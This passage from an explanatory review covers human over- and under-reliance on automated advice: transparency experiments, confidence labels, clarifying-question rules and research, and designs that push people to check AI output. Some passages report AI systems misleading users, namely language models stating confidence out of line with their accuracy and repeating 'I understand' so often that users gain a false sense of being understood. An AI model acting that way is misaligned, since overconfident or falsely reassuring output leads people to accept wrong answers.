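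A person can work out the answer without the aid, using only the map and the alerts. When the aid recommends the wrong vehicle, it has overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. The most transparent display reveals such errors by showing the aid's arithmetic as a graph. If the aid has counted rain on a route, a rain symbol and a number appear above that vehicle's bar; otherwise the symbol is missing. The graph works as a report of understanding because it shows which conditions the system took into account. In the small model, *r*, the chance that the report shows a misreading, would be close to 1.

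Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each, with an automated aid that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of them. About half the participants saw only the aid's final scores, and the others also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the aid's information was accurate. A response counted as a hit only if the participant accepted a correct recommendation and answered the accuracy question correctly.

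People who saw the calculation scored hits on 94 per cent of the correct recommendations, compared with 88 per cent for those who saw only the final scores. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.13, where 0.06 is conventionally medium and 0.14 large. People who saw only the final scores had far fewer hits when the aid was weak, by 1.06 standard deviations. This difference was not significant among those who saw the calculation.

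Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra under-reliance that a weak aid causes, but their strict definition of a hit leaves some doubt. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the accuracy of the information was not credited with a hit, and the weak aid gave inaccurate information more often. Part of the benefit may therefore come from recognising faulty information rather than from accepting more good advice.

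Showing people the calculation did not significantly increase the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. People who saw it rejected 76 per cent of the weak aid's wrong recommendations and 65 per cent of the strong aid's, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. They accepted about a third of the strong aid's wrong recommendations even though the screen showed each error. People who saw only the strong aid's final scores rejected a similar share, 67 per cent. These rates are rough, because the strong aid gave faulty information on only about 12 missions, and its recommendation was still correct on some of them.

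### More hits, but no more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives the clearest breakdown. Each of 131 students completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with the aid's full calculation. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants had up to 25 seconds to decide.

| Measure | Sparse display | Full calculation | Partial eta squared |
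|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | not significant |
| *d′* | 1.81 | 2.15 | 0.16 |
| *c* | −0.25 | −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 | 0.09 |

Transparency improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (measured by *d′*), but it also made them more inclined to agree. These two effects cancelled out when the advice was wrong, so over-reliance stayed at about 27 per cent. Under-reliance fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Participants also trusted the aid more and found the work less demanding.

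These averages imply about 83 correct decisions per 100 missions with the sparse display and 87 with the full one, compared with 75 for someone who always accepted. In 20 practice missions without any aid, the same students got about 83 per cent right. The sparse display may therefore have saved them time without improving their decisions. But they were still learning the task during practice, so they might have done better without the aid later.

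People caught no more errors when the errors were on the screen, perhaps because the errors were hard to spot. They could probably confirm good advice by glancing at the graph and seeing that it looked sensible, but to find an overlooked condition they had to notice a missing symbol, much as a doctor has to notice an allergy missing from an AI-written note. They then had to decide whether the error mattered, since the aid sometimes made harmless ones. Some may have accepted the graph without comparing it with the map. Gegoff and colleagues point out that researchers would need eye tracking or a similar method to establish what people check.

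*Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six of the group's experiments with this kind of task and finds the same pattern. The full display raised hits, *d′* and the inclination to agree, but people did not reject significantly more wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, so more transparency does not always raise *d′*.

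### Telling people how confident the system is

In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers had told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and both figures were accurate. People could use labels like these to decide when to look more closely.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but students did pay attention to them. They accepted 91 per cent of right advice when the aid was highly confident and 87 per cent when it was only somewhat confident. For wrong advice, the figures were 36 and 26 per cent. The labels changed how readily students accepted advice (*c*) but not how well they told right advice from wrong (*d′*).

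An accurate label could help only a little here because the students could already check the advice. The published averages imply that they were right on about 88 per cent of the missions with highly confident recommendations, and would have been right on 90 per cent if they had accepted every such recommendation. If they had done that and changed nothing else, they would have gained less than one correct decision per 100 missions. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulation where people steered a ship to avoid collisions.

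Confidence scores matter more when people have little other information for judging an answer. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time and usually stated higher confidence when it was right. Using only the stated confidence, participants correctly judged whether the AI was right for 89 per cent of the answers.

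Another group saw five wrong answers with high confidence scores after the first ten questions. Their average bet was 5 cents instead of 7, and they judged only 78 per cent of answers correctly. In a follow-up experiment with the same number of misleading answers, people's judgements had nearly recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not. A confidence score can therefore be very useful to someone who can't check the answer, but it can also mislead them when it is wrong.

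Most people do not notice a more moderate mismatch. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between three groups of 42.

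| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People adopted more advice as the AI's stated confidence rose, although its accuracy was no higher. Only 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI and 29 per cent of those with the underconfident one recognised that its confidence didn't match its accuracy. Reported trust was about the same in all three groups, so a questionnaire alone would again have missed a large change in behaviour.

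In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice questions. About three quarters then recognised the mismatch. They followed the overconfident AI's errors less often but also rejected more of its good advice, and their results did not improve significantly. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in the response criterion, *c*.

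### What language models know and what people think they know

A chatbot often gives an explanation without a confidence score, so readers have to guess how certain the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, taken from its internal probabilities. The calibration gap is how much less accurately people's confidence estimates how often the answers are right than the model's does. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

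With the models' ordinary explanations, people's confidence was worse than the models' on both measures. When the researchers selected explanations according to the model's confidence in each answer, both gaps narrowed for all three models, but people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models'.

This result is consistent with the vehicle experiments. The students choosing vehicles could check each recommendation, so a confidence label added little. Someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question can't easily check the answer, so explanations that match the model's confidence give them information they would otherwise lack. But the benefit depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and these models are no longer current. When a model is confidently wrong, matching its explanation to its confidence would make the error more convincing.

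### When more agreement looks like better judgement

Explanations can make a human-AI team more accurate without helping the person recognise errors. Suppose an AI gets 90 per cent of two-option questions right, a person gets 70 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. Even an explanation with no useful content will improve the results if it makes the person defer to the AI more often. If both get 80 per cent right, they disagree on 32 questions and each is right on 16. Deferring more often then gains nothing, and an explanation helps only if it helps the person tell when to defer.

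Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three sets of tasks to test whether explanations help people working with an AI about as accurate as they are. They note that earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best team. In their own experiments, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

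The same problem affects summaries of the transparency research. According to Pharmer and colleagues, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found a large benefit to the accuracy of people working with automation, a medium benefit to their speed and a significant increase in reliance. If the systems in the experiments it combined were usually better than the people, greater reliance could have produced some of the gain in accuracy. The pooled results of the vehicle experiments suggest that this is at least part of the explanation.

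In a less favourable analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect that the studies were too few or too varied to show. In separate narrative reviews, Bhaskara and colleagues and van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency generally helps. An average across such studies has limited use for a designer because "transparency" in them can mean raw data, a written reason, a confidence score or a lesson before the task.

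### Why the results disagree

Whether added information produces calibrated reliance depends largely on whether people can compare it with evidence of their own. The vehicle display showed the aid's calculations beside a map of the same conditions, and a back-translation gives writers a text to compare with their original message. People can't check a fluent reason for an answer this way unless they know the subject, and a confidence score only indicates how wary they should be.

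People also need enough attention to make the comparison. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants moved a ship on a screen and watched six others to find the one that was following or approaching it. An automated aid highlighted the most likely suspect and improved their results. Half of the participants also saw a sentence explaining the aid's choice, but this explanation had little effect. To check it, they had to remember how each ship had responded to their earlier moves. Patton and colleagues suggest that people may not attend to explanations during demanding tasks, because reading them competes with the task.

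Time pressure makes such competition worse, as with drivers who have seconds to compare a display with the road. But more time does not always make transparency useful. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people could study each mission before the advice appeared, and the full calculation did not improve their *d′*. They may already have worked out the answer. In a second experiment without this preview, the overall test for *d′* narrowly missed significance, though the difference between the sparse and full displays was closer to the researchers' earlier results. The researchers had also changed other parts of the design, so removing the preview may not explain why the two experiments differed.

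In the same experiments, people could choose when to see the calculation. They opened it on only 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. In the second experiment, 21 of 88 participants never opened it, although doing so took one click. Those who did open it often did so on the harder missions. This is a sensible way to save effort if people can tell which advice is doubtful, but an aid can also be wrong about a mission that looks easy. People were no more accurate with this choice than when the display was always sparse or always full.

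Complacency grows with a system's reliability, which would explain why people in Gegoff and colleagues' study rejected fewer of the strong aid's errors even when they could see its full calculation. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes an attempt to counter the problem in the same kind of task. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy, with or without the more transparent display.

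The recommendation itself may also interfere with calibrated reliance. *Deciphering automation transparency* points out that earlier experiments had always added information to a recommendation, which may encourage people to go along with it. A system could instead present its calculations and leave the choice to the person. People would then have no recommendation that they might accept too quickly, but they would lose the time it saves.

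When people rely on an aid too little, the designer may want them to agree with it more often. In an earlier ship-steering study that Pharmer and colleagues describe, students followed an aid's advice 71 per cent of the time, although it was right about 87 per cent of the time. They were especially reluctant to follow advice that broke the usual rule of passing behind another ship. Pharmer and colleagues then tested 72 students with an aid that took the rules into account, and told the students beforehand that it did. Students followed this aid more often and steered more safely. The explanation required no reading during the task, but it can't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers had also changed how the aid calculated its advice.

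## When to ask, and how to make people check

A system that is unsure what someone meant can stop and ask. Answering takes the user time even when the system would have guessed right, so a question is worth asking only if it saves more trouble than it causes.

### A rule for interrupting the user

Let *p* be the chance that the system's leading interpretation is right, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. If the system acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *A* every time, in minutes and irritation, and corrects a misreading with probability *q*. The expected loss is then *A* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

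(1 − *p*)*qL* > *A*.

Suppose a wrongly booked meeting takes 50 minutes to sort out and a question takes one minute to answer. If the question always corrects the misreading, the system should ask once the chance of a misreading exceeds 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the question corrects the misreading only 40 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1/(0.4 × 50), or 5 per cent.

In the small model of uncorrected misreadings, *q* equals *rd* because the question has to show the misreading and the user has to notice it. "Next Thursday, right?" doesn't show a misreading, so its *q* is zero and the system should never ask it, however unsure it is.

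Under this rule, the less attention people pay to questions, the fewer the system should ask, even though more of its mistakes then get through. At a 5 per cent chance of misreading, a fully attentive user loses one minute per request by answering the question. A user for whom *q* is 0.4 loses an average of 2.5 minutes whether the system asks or not.

Designers can also reduce *L*. If an undo button cuts the repair time from 50 minutes to 5, the threshold for the inattentive user rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and most questions become unnecessary.

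The rule treats *q* as fixed, but each needless question probably makes people less careful with the next, as happened with Anthropic's testers and their permission prompts. This is a reason to ask somewhat less often than the formula suggests. The rule also leaves out the possibility that a user answers wrongly and replaces a correct interpretation with a mistaken one.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

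This way of weighing an interruption goes back at least to 1999. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it that year to LookOut, a Microsoft prototype. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

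Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. The values below are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Appointment wanted | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0 |

If *x* is the chance that the user wants an appointment, the expected values are 1 − 0.8*x* for doing nothing, 0.7 + 0.1*x* for asking and *x* for acting. Doing nothing is best when *x* is below 33 per cent, asking is best between 33 and 78 per cent, and acting is best above 78 per cent. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, so the software should be surer that the user wants an appointment before it opens the window.

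When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the relevant week and let the user choose, which avoided both guessing and asking. An assistant unsure which date "next Thursday" means could open a calendar view that shows both possibilities.

Horvitz studied how long people read a message before they turned to the calendar, and used the results to time LookOut's offers. The paper does not test whether the thresholds served people better than a simpler rule.

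### A robot that asks when several options remain

Both calculations need a probability, and language models sometimes give a high one to a wrong answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

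1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four possible actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The researchers set the cut-off using about 400 example situations in which they have marked the right action. They look at the probability the model gave to the right action in each example and choose a cut-off that 85 per cent of those probabilities reach, apart from a small safety margin. In new situations of the same kind, the right action will then remain after step 3 at least 85 per cent of the time.

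Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. A model that often favours wrong actions gives the right ones low probabilities in the examples, which lowers the cut-off. More options then exceed it, and the robot asks more often. In a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help in 67 per cent of cases with one of Google's PaLM 2 models and in 86 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, both of which are now old.

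Ren and colleagues also had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked. But it asked at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method that used the model's probabilities without adjustment succeeded about as often, but asked at 72 per cent of steps.

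The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly (*q* = 1). If the kitchen robot asks in 67 per cent of cases and the person answers one question in ten wrongly, the success rate could fall almost seven points below the target. KnowNo also applies one error rate to every mistake, so putting an apple in the wrong bin counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The asking rule would give these two mistakes very different values of *L*.

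### How often language models ask

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined conversations from two services that ran on OpenAI models. Users clarified something in 6 per cent of their turns and the models in 2 per cent, which the researchers summarise as models being three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. This compares human users with model assistants. In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, the assistant also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns, so the figures don't show that models clarify less than a human assistant would.

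Other differences in the logs are harder to dismiss. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with a model, but in only 3 per cent with a human assistant. The models supplied more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. The models also said things like "I understand" so often that Shaikh and colleagues warn of a false sense of understanding, like the one ELIZA produced. However, the human assistants handled a narrower range of tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

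The researchers built a test of 1,740 prompts from the same logs, some of which call for a clarifying question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved correctly on 96 per cent of the prompts that needed no question, but on only 2 per cent of those that did. The test's labels are based on how users continued the conversation with an older model, so "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, although a good direct answer would satisfy many people.

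Preference training, in which a model learns from choices between pairs of replies, may partly explain why language models ask fewer questions than people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found questions in 18.4 per cent of the rejected replies in one dataset used for this training, but in only 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones. The longer they trained an open model on those preferences, the less its questions and acknowledgements matched those of people giving emotional support. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of turns, well above the human rate of 28 per cent, and still often came at different points from the human ones.

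Later models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with a piece of information missing. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh given that every task was incomplete, though an agent could sometimes succeed anyway.

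Most of the questions also came late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. To test how such a delay affects success, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points. The next table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for one set of tasks that required software tools.

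| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

In the asking rule, *q* falls as the agent builds on its mistake, and it falls fastest when the agent has the wrong goal. Some of these groups contained few tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The paper's results on coding tasks contradict the claim in its abstract that any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Agents that learned of a missing rule 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those that never did.

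### Can they ask well when told to?

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 programming jobs based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, where several of the researchers work. Each agent first questioned a simulated client. One copy then answered questions about what the client wanted, while another built the software with no further help.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 87.5 per cent on the questions and software that passed every test on 67 of the 100 jobs. An agent can evidently describe most of a client's requirements correctly and still deliver something that doesn't meet them. Some of the gap between the two scores comes from the marking, because a half-right answer earned half a mark, while a single failed test meant the whole job failed.

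The agents had instructions to clarify the details, and another model checked each of the client's replies before passing it on. The results therefore show how well these models ask under favourable conditions, but not how often they would stop to ask without being told.

### Training a model to ask

Prompting still has the weakness that Shaikh and colleagues found in 2023. In the experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. The paper proposes training with two separate rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other teaches it how, by measuring how much the user's reply helps:

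log P(right answer | request and reply) − log P(right answer | request alone).

For the calendar request, the reply "the 15th" makes the right date far more probable, so the question that prompted it receives a large reward. "Would you like me to move it?" would receive almost no reward, because the reply "Yes" doesn't help identify the date. Calculating the reward requires a known right answer, which is available during training but not when the system is in use.

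*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a similar effort with bug reports. The researchers removed information from real reports and trained a small model on 3,000 examples of questions about the gaps. The model learned how to phrase clarifying questions but not how to reliably find what was missing, so it often asked for details the report already contained and fell back on stock questions. They then added a second stage of training that rewarded more specific and useful questions.

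OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general guidance on when their models should ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, which is the asking rule in words. It also lets a model state an assumption and carry on. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, without reading too much into what the user "really" wants. On long tasks, it encourages them to keep working while a question is open and to make their choices clear and reversible, but to take special care before destructive actions. Neither document shows how often the models follow this guidance.

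A stated assumption burdens the user less than a question because the work continues. But the user can overlook it, so it has a lower *q*. It therefore suits cases where *L* is small or the action is easy to undo.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Explicit confirmation in speech systems and the clarifying questions in plan mode both depend on users thinking about their answers, and some designs try to make them do so.

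One way to make people check is to have them commit to an answer before the system shows its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people wait for the AI's suggestion or click to request it. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Together, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

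People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's still often give up right answers when the AI is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment on meals for people with diabetes, in which 108 people answered 20 questions alone and then again with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right, or 46 per cent. The dermatology doctors who used CORA also answered first, and gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so the figures might have been worse without the commitment.

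Chen and colleagues then gave each participant one of six further aids. Displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but having the AI ask questions that prompted reflection did not, nor did asking people to enter their own confidence. With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper is also inconsistent about explanations. Written ones led to better decisions according to its abstract, but visual ones did according to its results.

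With a calendar assistant, committing first would mean that the user picks the date before seeing the assistant's choice. This would catch the error over "next Thursday" almost every time, but the user would have done much of the assistant's job. Committing first makes more sense for a diagnosis or a large payment.

### Making the check easier

If people skip checks because checking is hard work, designers can make it easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies that tested this idea with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, an explanation that was easy to check against the maze reduced over-reliance, because checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. On easy mazes, it made little difference. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer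 paid more.

These results fit the view that people weigh the effort of checking against what it might save them. They also explain why "Thursday 8 October" is a better report than a paragraph of reasons. The user can check the date at a glance without having to do anything unpleasant first, which avoids much of the resentment that forcing designs cause.

People may not check advice even when checking is easy. In the vehicle experiments, showing students the aid's mistakes did not make them accept wrong advice less often. Errors may be unusually easy to spot in mazes, because a path that runs through a wall is plainly wrong, whereas the vehicle display revealed an error by leaving out a symbol.

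### Practising with failures

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) changed the training instead of the display. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though participants still checked less than they should have. The study is too small to show much about how many wrong diagnoses such training would prevent.

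The pedestrian experiment suggests that even one failure can have some effect, since nobody in one of its two groups walked into the road the second time the light was wrong.

Such training takes time, and an organisation can require it of pilots or plant operators but not realistically of everyone who uses a calendar assistant. Software could instead insert an occasional false report during normal use and reveal it before the system acted on it. That would remind people to check, but it would also annoy them, and a planted error that the system did act on could do real damage.

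### Warning people only when they rely too much

The designs described so far burden everyone, including people who are already careful. Okamura and Yamada tried to interrupt only those who were overtrusting the drone in their pothole task. Their software warned participants who chose automatic inspection when the drone was less accurate than a person, if they had also done so in either of the previous two inspections. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

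The written message worked best. In bad weather, people who could receive it inspected 63 per cent of the images themselves, compared with 22 per cent for people who got no warnings. As people adjusted, the share who triggered the message fell from 48 per cent at the first opportunity to 7 per cent at the last. It was the only warning that referred to people's choice, and Okamura and Yamada suspect that this told them how to respond.

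Accuracy in bad weather was 72 per cent with the message and 60 per cent without warnings, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant. Still, the gap is about what one would expect. In these conditions, people judged roughly 86 per cent of images correctly by eye and the drone 50 per cent, so increasing the share inspected by eye from 22 to 63 per cent should raise accuracy from about 58 to 73 per cent. The researchers expected a manual inspection to take five seconds longer than an automatic one, so the extra checking would add about two seconds per image on average. The analysis leaves out 78 of the original 194 participants, who flew off course and ran out of time.

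A similar message in the vehicle task did not improve accuracy. One difference is that the drone's users had a better alternative one click away, whereas users in the vehicle task were told to look more closely at a display whose errors they had trouble seeing.

Okamura and Yamada could time their warnings because they controlled the drone's reliability and had a good estimate of how well people would do by eye. For other systems, they suggest calculating the machine's reliability from its sensor models and algorithms, and estimating people's success from the task and conditions or, failing that, from trial runs. That might work for a type of task, such as inspecting roads in fog, but these estimates are much harder to make for a single sentence. An assistant that assigns a 99 per cent probability to 8 October will not ask about the date or warn the user. If the user meant the 15th, they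 can notice the mistake only if the assistant's report includes the date.
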